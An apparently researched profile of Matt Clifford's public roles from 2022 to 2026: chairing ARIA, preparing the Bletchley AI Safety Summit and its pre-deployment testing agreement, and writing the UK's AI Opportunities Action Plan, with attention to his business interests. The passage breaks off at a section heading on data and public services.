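# Matt Clifford: Chair of ARIA and Adviser on UK AI Policy, 2022–2026

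## What ARIA is and what its chair could decide

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who held several public posts in research funding and artificial intelligence (AI) between 2022 and 2026. He served longest as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk, high-reward research. While chair, he also prepared an international AI safety summit for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and wrote an AI plan for Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, whom he then advised in Downing Street. He left ARIA in September 2026, days after announcing a job at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

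Clifford oversaw a public funder of AI research while advising ministers on AI policy, and he came from a business that takes stakes in technology companies. How much this combination matters depends on what each post allowed him to decide.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| August 2022 – September 2026 | Chair of ARIA |
| 2023 | Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
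| 2023 | Ties to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team examining the risks of the most capable AI models |
| 2024 – January 2025 | Author of the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 2025 | Prime Minister's Adviser on AI Opportunities |
| September 2026 | Anthropic |

Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, announced Clifford's appointment as chair of ARIA on 19 July 2022 in a UK government press notice, *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, which did not give the length of his term. Clifford and the first chief executive, Ilan Gur, took up their posts on 15 August, according to a ministerial answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. ARIA did not exist in law until 25 January 2023, when the main sections of the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) came into force. The Act sets no fixed term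 for the chair. The minister decides the terms of appointment and can remove the chair on any grounds the minister thinks appropriate. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) records that Clifford was reappointed in September 2025, a little over three years after he started.

### Entrepreneur First and Innovate UK

When Kwarteng appointed him, Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, the investment company he had co-founded. Entrepreneur First backs people before they have a company and takes a stake in what they go on to build, whereas conventional venture capital firms buy stakes in existing companies. Any return comes years later, from the companies that grow. The UK government credited Entrepreneur First with helping to build technology companies worth over $10 billion.

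ARIA works in a similar way. It hires programme directors for three to five years and expects them to work out what deserves funding after they arrive. On 3 September 2025, Clifford described this in an investor's terms to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, saying that ARIA should not run a programme unless the programme's success would justify the agency's existence even if everything else failed (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

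Investors were put in charge of ARIA, although Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser and the best-known advocate of such an agency, had suggested to a parliamentary hearing in 2021 that he would prefer researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria's CEO and chair to be tech start-up investors*. Peter Highnam, deputy director of DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, withdrew from the chief executive's job before Gur got it, according to Research Professional News' *Ilan Gur appointed CEO of £800 million R&D funding agency*.

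The same background explains later worries about Clifford's interests. An investor with stakes in young technology companies gains when policy favours such companies, and may gain directly if a public funder gives one of them money. Companies received 21.4% of the money ARIA awarded in 2025–26, and 85% of that went to small and medium-sized firms. There was also a link through staff, because Pippy James, who helped build ARIA from the start and became its deputy chief executive that year, had been global product manager at Entrepreneur First. None of this is evidence of favour, and the chair had no part in choosing who received grants.

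Clifford had also served on the council of Innovate UK, the state agency that supports innovation in business. That experience seems to have shaped his view of what makes a funder willing to take risks. Emily Darlington, an MP who had helped to set up Innovate UK's predecessor, told him that its founders had tried to build in the same appetite for risk, but that it had faded. Clifford answered that Innovate UK's board does not govern it and that it has no separate mandate to take risks. He thought the government would need to change the law, or do something equivalent, to make it more like ARIA.

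### The law and the money

UK Parliament gave ARIA two unusual protections. Section 3 of the Act lets the agency give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Section 8 prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. Clifford told the Commons science committee that the first of these helped in dealings with the National Audit Office, which checks public bodies for value for money. The tolerance covers science only. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), legal and operational risks should stay at a conventional level, and Clifford put ARIA's appetite for financial risk at zero. (DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sponsored ARIA until 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over.)

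ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which members of the public can demand documents from most public bodies. A House of Lords briefing noted that MPs questioned this while the bill was going through in 2021. In 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, pointed out that DARPA has no such exemption. Clifford replied that ARIA publishes far more than it must, and that he would not swap this for a legal duty and a more closed culture. His claim has some support, as ARIA (2025) listed planned purchases as small as a £25,000 report for one AI programme. According to the government's reply to a Lords question in Hansard's *ARIA* (2025), the agency also publishes its answers to every request under the separate Environmental Information Regulations, which do bind it. Still, voluntary disclosure does not let outsiders choose the subject, as freedom of information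 requests would.

The government gave ARIA £800 million to last until 2025–26, a sum confirmed in the UK government's *Letter to Chair of BEIS Select Committee*. ARIA's budget for 2025–26 was £184 million. DSIT then planned £220 million for 2026–27, £300 million in each of the next two years and £400 million in 2029–30, a total of £1.22 billion. DARPA, by comparison, has about $4 billion a year.

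A public body normally writes a business case for each large project and waits for its department, and often the Treasury, to approve it. ARIA needed approval for only one case, which covered the whole of its first settlement. At the 2025 hearing, Kit Malthouse, a former minister, asked Clifford and Gur whether this arrangement had hidden conditions. They explained that ARIA does not hold the cash in its own account but draws it down as needed. At that point its finance staff talk to the department's finance staff, without reopening the choice of research. "The case is made once," Clifford told him. Gur added that the Treasury had examined ARIA's budgets closely during the 2025 spending review, so the scrutiny comes every few years instead of project by project.

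Much of this freedom depends more on agreement than on statute. The Act allows the minister to attach conditions to ARIA's grants and to issue national security directions that it must obey. The promise that ministers will not choose its research appears in the framework agreement, which conveys no legal powers, and in the UK government's *ARIA independence agreement*, a statement of political intent that creates no enforceable duties. ARIA therefore relied heavily on goodwill in Whitehall, and maintaining it was largely the chair's job, since the board normally communicates with the minister through the chair.

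### Who decides what

A programme director proposes a programme, publishes the thesis behind it for comment, and chooses the projects. The chief executive approves the programme and its major funding decisions. The board, which the chair leads, sets ARIA's overall appetite for risk and oversees its finances and procedures. Clifford told the Commons science committee that the board does not get involved in programmes or projects, and that ARIA would probably be a lot less successful if it did. ARIA's founders feared that committees would choose whatever nobody objected to, so even its ethics committee is kept informed and gives advice but has no veto.

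The chair's strongest power is over the appointment and pay of ARIA's executives. The minister appointed Gur, but UK Parliament gave the chair the power to appoint every later chief executive and the board's other executive members. The chair must first consult the non-executive members and obtain the minister's consent, which the minister may refuse only on national security grounds. The chair also sets these executives' pay, again with the minister's consent. Executive pay at ARIA can be high; Gur's package came to £455,000 in 2024–25, nearly three times the Prime Minister's salary, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025).

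The agreement with DSIT required the chair to ensure that ARIA had a robust policy on conflicts of interest, a duty that looks more important in hindsight. Malthouse asked what would stop a programme director from leaving for an organisation they had funded. Gur replied that directors could not fund anything in which they might have a financial interest, but that ARIA was still developing rules on leaving, which he hoped to bring to the board about four weeks later. Under the planned rules, a director who began talks with a possible employer would have to tell ARIA at once and withdraw from related decisions. No director was due to leave for another 18 months, so the gap had done no known harm, though by then the agency had committed hundreds of millions of pounds.

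### Safeguarded AI

The programme closest to Clifford's other work was Safeguarded AI, which looks for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Its programme director, David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, conceived it after noticing that AI researchers had little contact with mathematicians who work on formal verification, the practice of proving that a system meets a written specification. Tests only sample a system's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every case within its assumptions. An engineer could in principle let an AI run part of a factory or an electricity grid knowing, with certainty or to a stated probability, that it would stay within set limits. However, the proof would only be as good as the mathematical model of the factory or grid it relied on.

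Dalrymple expected companies to ignore a method that only restricted AI, so he looked for industries that could not use AI without the guarantee it offered. Gur told the Commons science committee that one result is a project between the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca on AI control of drug manufacturing. Manufacturers cannot automate some of these processes today because they do not know enough about how the controls would affect the drugs.

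As chief executive, Gur approved Safeguarded AI. Clifford could not commission the programme, pick its projects or stop one. He could lead the board in deciding how much scientific failure ARIA would accept, question how it reviewed its programmes, and choose Gur's successor. That successor, Kathleen Fisher, now approves Safeguarded AI's spending and comes from the same field. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, reported that she is a specialist in formal methods and had run a DARPA project on provably secure software for military vehicles.

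ARIA reported that during 2025–26 it had "pivoted" parts of its Safeguarded AI programme towards the technical foundations and tools that future approaches would need, which suggests less emphasis on early applications. In his letter in the same report, Clifford attributed the revisions in ARIA's AI work to the speed of progress in the field. Gur was chief executive for most of that year, as Fisher took over only in February 2026. In July 2025 ARIA also signed a collaboration agreement with the AI Security Institute, the government body that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. ARIA can make such agreements on its own authority.

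### ARIA's record under Clifford

At the September 2025 hearing, Gur said that ARIA had committed roughly £450 million to research programmes. Onwurah cited a Research Professional News report that the agency had spent £16.5 million on research in two years and had almost £600 million left. Gur replied that this was expected, since ARIA pays for programmes over three to five years and had to hire its first directors before it could fund anything. Clifford blamed notice periods. The law did not allow ARIA to incorporate without a chief finance officer, and the one it found could not leave her old job for a long time.

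Later accounts mostly support them. ARIA reports research spending of £16.5 million for 2024–25 and £128.5 million for 2025–26, nearly eight times as much. Its total spending in 2025–26 was £152.3 million, still £31.7 million below the limit Parliament had authorised. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because it adjusts funding as results come in. That is reasonable for a funder of risky research, but it makes underspending hard to criticise. The number of weak projects ARIA closes will be a better test. Gur had mentioned two closures by September 2025, both in the programme on cheaper computing hardware for AI.

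The complaint about geography was better founded. Steve Race, an MP for Exeter, noted that over half of ARIA's funding went to London and the south-east. Allison Gardner, who represents a seat in the West Midlands, found that her region had received 0.8%. Gur answered that programme directors choose the proposals that best fit their thesis, whatever the institution, and that ambitious southern institutions had probably been quicker to apply. Two directors were about to tour eight or nine regions to attract a wider range of applicants. London and the south-east had a smaller share in 2025–26, at 40% of the money awarded, but another 27.6% went to the East of England, which includes Cambridge. The West Midlands received 1%, and ARIA's breakdown does not list Wales or Northern Ireland. Fisher conceded to a Lords committee in September 2026 that "we are not where we want to be", and said that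 ARIA was adding new hiring processes to change this.

Exploring Climate Cooling, a programme on ways to cool the planet deliberately, drew the fiercest public reaction. Gardner told the Commons science committee that a backlash had ended one project, but ARIA later corrected the record, stating that it had closed none of them. An oversight committee of international experts reviews every proposal recommended for funding and advises the chief executive. It cannot stop a project, but its members can voice concerns in public at any time. ARIA responded to the criticism by publishing the proposals and contracts, and Gur insisted that nothing in the programme would release toxic chemicals into the environment. Clifford thanked the Secretary of State for a robust defence of ARIA's independence and called the episode a crucial test of its mandate. It also tested the chair's role, since ministers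 could have put conditions on ARIA's money but left the decision with ARIA.

The choice of Gur's successor was the largest decision that the law left to Clifford himself. He told MPs that 330 people had applied and that it was the strongest field he had seen for any role. ARIA gave the number as 314 when it named Fisher on 19 November 2025. Times Higher Education expected her DARPA career to raise questions about whether ARIA would turn towards defence research. ARIA replied that its mission and model would stay the same.

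In 2026 critics turned to how ARIA commercialises its research. ARIA pays nine organisations, which it calls Activation Partners, to help scientists turn results into companies, and also has an unfunded partnership with Google DeepMind. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked at a Lords hearing on 8 September why most of the Activation Partners were American. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners", passing the best of ARIA's intellectual property to investors abroad. Fisher answered that the partners must set up operations in the UK and invest all the money there, and that a company's survival matters more than where its investment comes from. ARIA adds that its money pays for fellowships, networks and similar work, and does not go into the partners' venture funds.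 In June a minister had told Parliament that more than 80% of ARIA's funding goes to teams based in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026).

Those replies deal with where ARIA's money goes, but Drayson was asking who will own the companies in ten years. Fisher answered that keeping them in the UK is "not only Aria's responsibility". It is too early to know which of them is right. By 2026, one partner, Fifty Years, had helped start 26 companies, which had together raised a little over £7.5 million.

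## 2023: the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

As chair of ARIA, Clifford had no say over individual AI projects. He took on a more direct role in AI policy on 24 April 2023, when Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said that Clifford would advise the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary on developing the taskforce until they appointed a chair.

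At that stage the Taskforce was as much about economic growth as safety. The government planned to spend the money on AI infrastructure and AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months.

### Clifford, Hogarth and the Taskforce

Clifford's interim role lasted less than two months. On 18 June ministers named Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, as chair. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the Technology Secretary and had authority to make decisions quickly. By then the emphasis had changed, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first in the run-up to a global summit later that year.

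The newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) made Clifford vice-chair of an expert advisory board in its first progress report, on 7 September. Other members included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. According to the report, Clifford's appointment was a way to coordinate the Taskforce with the summit, which he was by then helping to prepare.

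Hogarth and his civil servants built the team. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Eleven weeks later, his researchers had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the second progress report, put the figure at 150 years and the number of partner organisations at 11.

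The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit in November. On 8 November, Emran Mian, the DSIT official responsible for digital technologies, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next. The government promised to keep funding at that level until the end of the decade (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Clifford stayed on as an adviser. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates his membership of the institute's advisory board from 3 November 2023 and still listed it as current in February 2025, the month the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute.

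### The "two years" interview

On 5 June, while he was still standing in for a chair, Clifford gave an interview to the British channel TalkTV. A week earlier, the heads of several AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Clifford told the interviewer that the models he expected within two years could help people to make biological weapons or launch cyber attacks that would "kill many humans – not all humans". Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "I think it is not zero", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). (Verdict, a business technology site, reported this as a "zero" chance.)

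The Times led its front page with the claim that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Clifford objected and posted parts of the transcript on Twitter. Church Times' *AI reporting looks for agency in the wrong places* (2023) quotes a passage in which he said that "no one knows" the timing and that two years was at the most bullish end of expert predictions. He added that Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought it could take decades. The IET, a professional body for engineers, reported that he said the headlines did not reflect his views.

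Clifford gave a two-year timeframe for weapons that could kill many people, and the headline was close to his own words on that point. His doubts about the two-year date concerned the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, as The Irish Times makes clear. The headline was misleading mainly because it left out the other half of his answer. Church Times was therefore too generous to him when it concluded that the story had almost reversed his meaning.

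By the autumn he took a milder view of the weapons risk. In June he had said that people could already use AI to create new recipes for biological weapons. In November he told the Commons science committee that the risk from existing models was relatively low, and that it was an open question whether one could help to plan a biological attack from start to finish. He had also argued in June for global regulation, and The National (2023) quoted him urging people to start thinking about it at once, but the agreement he helped to negotiate over the following months was voluntary.

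### Preparing the summit

On 10 August the government named Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's representatives for the AI Safety Summit, a temporary diplomatic post often called "sherpa". Black had been the UK's sherpa for the G7 and G20 and a deputy national security adviser. Clifford came from business, and the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* noted that this was rare for such a post.

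They had little time. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a note published the same day by the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the summit had no final date or guest list, and that nobody outside government knew what it was supposed to produce or whether China could come. Clifford said he arrived in the department about ten weeks before the hearing on 8 November and would leave that Friday, 10 November. DSIT's register dates the post from 1 August to 2 November, the last day of the summit. He seems to have stayed on for the handover, since he left the hearing to catch a train to meet the French team that would run a later summit.

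The representatives could shape the agenda, the guest list and the texts, but Sunak made the largest political choices, including the decision to invite China. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called that decision "a very big call" that presumably needed American consent. Clifford worked with Chinese officials over the summer, and spoke to the White House and the US Department of Commerce every week, then every day as the summit approached.

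### What the summit agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Clifford told the Commons science committee that his team would probably have been content, back in the summer, to put AI safety on the international agenda. He then listed four more substantial results.

All 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Clifford described it as the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, what risks it brings and how countries might work together on them. Even the definition had been contentious, and the negotiators kept the text fairly general to get so many signatures. The declaration creates no formal obligations, so its practical value depended on the other three results.

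The same countries agreed to produce a scientific report on AI, with Bengio as chair. Clifford compared it, with some hesitation, to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Each country would nominate experts without large commercial interests, mostly academics, and a small secretariat would draft the report. The panel would summarise existing research and make no recommendations. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, worried that a report needing agreement from 28 countries would be out of date immediately. Clifford answered that this was why the UK had pushed for another summit in six months instead of twelve, and that Bengio had committed to finishing by then. Of the four results, this one has lasted best. The panel published an interim report in May 2024, in time for the second summit, and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

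South Korea and France agreed to host two further summits. When Bell asked whether these would still be about safety, Clifford said that was for the hosts to decide, although they had accepted on that basis. South Korea kept the focus on safety in May 2024. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and adoption, and the UK and the United States declined to sign its final declaration. India hosted another in February 2026, so the meetings have continued for longer than Clifford promised, though they are no longer mainly about safety.

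### The testing agreement

The fourth result was an agreement on pre-deployment testing, in which governments examine a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, mostly by itself. Clifford called that responsible but did not think it would be enough in future. Companies know too little about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and competition would push them to release models sooner.

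Nine developers agreed to work with the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks. Seven of the developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The UK added Mistral, a French company that favours open models, and Elon Musk's AI company.

Clifford told MPs that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. If a company planned to offer a chatbot, they should be able to test the chatbot, and if customers could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers should be able to do that too. For an open model, which anyone can download and alter, he said they should test the full model. The UK's agreements also stopped companies from using the testers' questions in later models, which matters when the questions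 draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

For the same reason, the UK did not ask for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the company's controls. Clifford argued that testers did not need the weights of a model that the public could use only through the company's service. His argument holds for misuse by customers but leaves out the danger that someone steals the weights. Testing without the weights was also a more modest aim than the "deep model access" that, according to the Taskforce's September report, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it. In November officials were still negotiating the detailed contracts with those three companies.

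China was absent from the session on testing, and some reports suggested that it had refused to sign. Clifford said there had been no disagreement and that the organisers had always planned to limit that session to like-minded countries, because the tests were intrusive and these governments already cooperated on security. He added that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. Chinese ministers instead joined a parallel session on the scientific report, which they supported.

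Dawn Butler, another MP on the committee, asked whether the companies had to keep their promise. Clifford said the promise was not a law and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

For almost three years they largely kept to it. The AI Safety Institute reported in early 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described giving British and American government testers access at several stages of a model's development, which was more than Clifford had asked for. The tests also produced useful warnings. The AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could break into poorly defended computer systems, and advised organisations to improve their basic security.

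In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before the model's launch on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations got access, and that Anthropic, which Clifford joined that month, had not publicly explained why. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* explains that only approved partners could use the model. Clifford's 2023 rule gives little guidance here, because Anthropic was not releasing the model to the public in any form.

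Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fear in the UK that only Washington would get to review frontier models. That fear soon looked reasonable. On 25 September Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that withholding them would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

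The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The testing agreement has therefore survived, but it now depends on the American government's consent as well as the companies' goodwill, and Clifford had warned MPs only about the companies.

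### Present harms and civil society

Before the summit, critics complained that it focused on possible catastrophes and gave large companies too much room, at the expense of people already affected by AI and the groups that represent them. The University of Oxford (2023) collected its academics' reactions to a speech by Sunak. One argued that studying short-term risks would also help with longer-term ones. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to Sunak's case against rushing to regulate, which he thought ignored years of research into how AI works and how it affects people.

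When Butler raised the complaint about the guest list, Mian replied that the supposed split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction was "massively oversold". Officials had met the Royal Society, the British Academy and others beforehand, and had published a list of the civil society groups that attended.

Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also denied that the summit had excluded bias. The institute had shown delegates that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. But he accepted that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety questions.

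He answered the charge that big companies had shaped the rules for their own benefit by saying that those building unusually powerful systems should face unusual scrutiny. The tests applied to a few very large companies, not to small firms. He argued that if developers made their models safe, a small business could build on them without repeating the checks.

The complaint about priorities was harder to answer than the one about invitations. Greg Clark, then the committee's chair, said that the United States was already giving its agencies detailed instructions on uses of AI such as tenant screening and facial matching. Mian said that British regulators had not shown that they lacked powers, and that the government had no plans for an AI bill. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop faked videos from disrupting an election, and Mian did not know. Clifford said that outside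 frontier AI the technology mostly made old problems bigger, so regulators needed more skills and staff, not new powers. Clark replied that this was worth checking rather than assuming.

### Clifford's interests in 2023

Clifford was chair of ARIA and chief executive of Entrepreneur First while he negotiated with AI companies. He told MPs that the companies he helped people build at Entrepreneur First were "primarily in AI". The announcement of his summit post said he would act separately from his role at ARIA. It also mentioned Entrepreneur First, but did not say how officials would deal with its investments.

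The government was much more open about Hogarth. On the day it announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to mitigations, the conditions officials set to let someone with a conflict of interest stay in a post. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies at their June 2023 price so that he would not gain from his time in office. He gave up any personal profit from a fourth, Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had not considered it a conflict.

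DSIT's register for Clifford lists mitigations only for his 2025 post as an adviser, not for the summit. The Taskforce said all its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts, and DSIT later stated that Clifford had declared all relevant conflicts to its most senior official. He may have agreed to unpublished conditions in 2023, but the public could not check because the department released his declaration only on 10 October 2024, after a freedom of information request (DSIT, *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein*, 2024).

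The version from February 2025 names about 40 direct investments. None is in any of the nine developers that joined the testing agreement, though the list also includes funds without their holdings. It marks Faculty as sold, but Clifford still held those shares when he agreed the terms of his 2025 post, long after Hogarth had agreed to sell his own. The two men's registers also overlap, because Clifford had invested in Plural, the investment firm where Hogarth is a partner, and in Phasecraft, a company Hogarth chairs. These documents do not show whether Clifford had made those investments by 2023.

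Entrepreneur First's portfolio was far larger. Democracy for Sale later obtained a list of 449 companies in which the firm held stakes (*Starmer AI advisor has financial interests in almost 500 tech firms*). Clifford argued that the burden of safety should fall on large developers, leaving start-ups free to build on their models. This suited companies like those in the portfolio, so he had a commercial interest in the policy he was defending to MPs. That does not make his argument a bad one, and the government had taken a similar line in a white paper published before he began advising on the Taskforce.

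When Butler asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the AI Safety Institute, he said, "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders." He added that he would help the institute in any way consistent with his responsibilities to them. Later in the hearing he spoke of his "final three days in public life", although he was still chair of ARIA and, according to DSIT's dates, had joined the institute's advisory board five days earlier.

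In December he stepped down as chief executive of Entrepreneur First to work full-time on AI at the firm, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI* (2023). Hogarth had committed not to share non-public information from his government role with outside interests. DSIT's register contains no such commitment from Clifford for his work on the summit.

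## 2024–2025: the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the post in Downing Street

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and on 26 July the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that Clifford would write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford had negotiated with other governments about the dangers of AI under Sunak, but Kyle wanted AI to bring economic growth. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: terms of reference* (2024) covers how the UK could build a globally competitive AI sector, how businesses could adopt AI, how the state could use it to improve public services, and how to strengthen what all this depends on, such as data, infrastructure and regulation.

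Clifford reported to Kyle and worked with DSIT officials. Footnotes in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) mention interviews with business leaders in August 2024. DSIT's register gives 3 September as the end of his work as lead reviewer, but the footnotes also cite a document accessed on 3 December, so work on the text continued for months after his formal role ended. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025 and made Clifford the Prime Minister's adviser the same day.

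### The argument of the plan

The plan has 50 recommendations in three parts. Thirty concern foundations: computing power, data, skills and regulation. Another 19 concern the use of AI in public services and business. The last part, on building AI companies at home, has only one recommendation, but it is the conclusion of Clifford's argument. He assumed that most advanced economies would soon do much of what the first two parts proposed, and argued that a country that stopped there would buy its AI from foreign companies and have little say over how it worked.

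He called this an "asymmetric bet". If progress in AI slowed, the UK would still benefit from existing models, better infrastructure and better skills. If progress continued, a country with no stake in advanced AI would leave decisions about science and work to others. Clifford said much less about the costs of investing too much, such as idle data centres or failed companies. His estimate that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 came from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK.

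### What ministers accepted

The government said in a press release, republished by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, that it would take forward all 50 recommendations. Its formal reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), was more qualified. Ministers agreed with 47 recommendations and partially agreed with two. On the remaining one, on copyright, they said only that they had launched a consultation. Even where they agreed, they sometimes promised less than Clifford had asked for.

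| No. | What Clifford recommended | What ministers answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ten-year investment commitment for AI infrastructure | Agreed, but promised a ten-year "roadmap" |
| 13 | A copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI | Partially agreed; would consider what role government might play |
| 21 | Easier visa routes for graduates of top AI universities | Partially agreed; pointed to existing visas |
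| 24 | Copyright rules at least as competitive as the EU's | Had launched a consultation |
| 28 | A duty on all regulators to report yearly on how they enabled AI innovation | Agreed, but would "request" this of regulators with significant AI work |
| 36 | Pay for government AI specialists of at least 75% of the private-sector rate | Agreed to hire outside talent, without mentioning pay |
| 50 | A unit able to invest in AI companies | Agreed to a new "function", without mentioning direct investment |

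The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, published on 29 January 2026, reported that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The government was judging itself against its own commitments, which were sometimes weaker than the plan's recommendations.

Outside assessments were less enthusiastic. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the result "a solid C" and noted that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The trade body techUK welcomed the update but argued in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that the government now had to deliver. Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, described the anniversary as "a predictable flurry of reassurance".

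### Computing power and electricity

Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030, but he gave no starting figure. A later UK government infographic listed capacity as 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.) Ministers therefore chose the higher 2025 figure as the baseline, since twenty times the 2024 figure would have been 40.

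The tenfold rise between 2024 and 2025 came mainly from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that was already close to opening when Clifford's recommendations appeared, so the plan contributed little to it. The government has since committed £2 billion to reaching the 2030 target.

Clifford expected each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing by 2030, so a twentyfold expansion would need only about two and a half times the spending on chips. But he assumed that AI's computing needs would grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold over five years. He wrote that the UK needed to "run to stand still". By his figures, public researchers would still fall further behind the leading companies. He also wanted independent programme directors to decide who could use the machines, and suggested DARPA or ARIA as the model.

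Most of the new capacity was to come from private data centres. Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, where developers would get faster planning decisions and easier access to clean power. The first was Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. By January 2026 the government had named five zones and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. But connecting a zone to the grid is much harder than naming it, and the government listed moving "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

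Electricity has turned out to be the main obstacle. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that the grid could not supply a site in Essex promoted as the UK's largest AI supercomputer. The developer, Nscale, planned to open it in 2027 but is unlikely to do so before 2030, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026). The site is not in one of the five zones, but the problem is national. In *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) cites figures from the energy regulator Ofgem showing that about 315 data centre projects are waiting for 73 gigawatts of power, while only about 2 gigawatts of data centres are connected. Developers will probably never build many of these projects, but even a small share would strain the grid.

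*Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 29 October that a Budget pledge to speed up grid connections came while projects were stuck in planning. Ministers have not changed course. In November the growth minister said that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure", according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026).

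The environmental objection is that the new data centres will use too much energy and water. Clifford recommended that the government reduce the "sustainability" risks, and ministers set up an AI Energy Council to bring energy and AI companies together. They also pointed to small modular reactors in North Wales, which nobody has built yet. InternetUA reports plans to give about 100 data centres their own gas power stations. Neither Clifford's plan nor the government's response mentions the large amounts of water that data centres can need for cooling.

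### Data and public services

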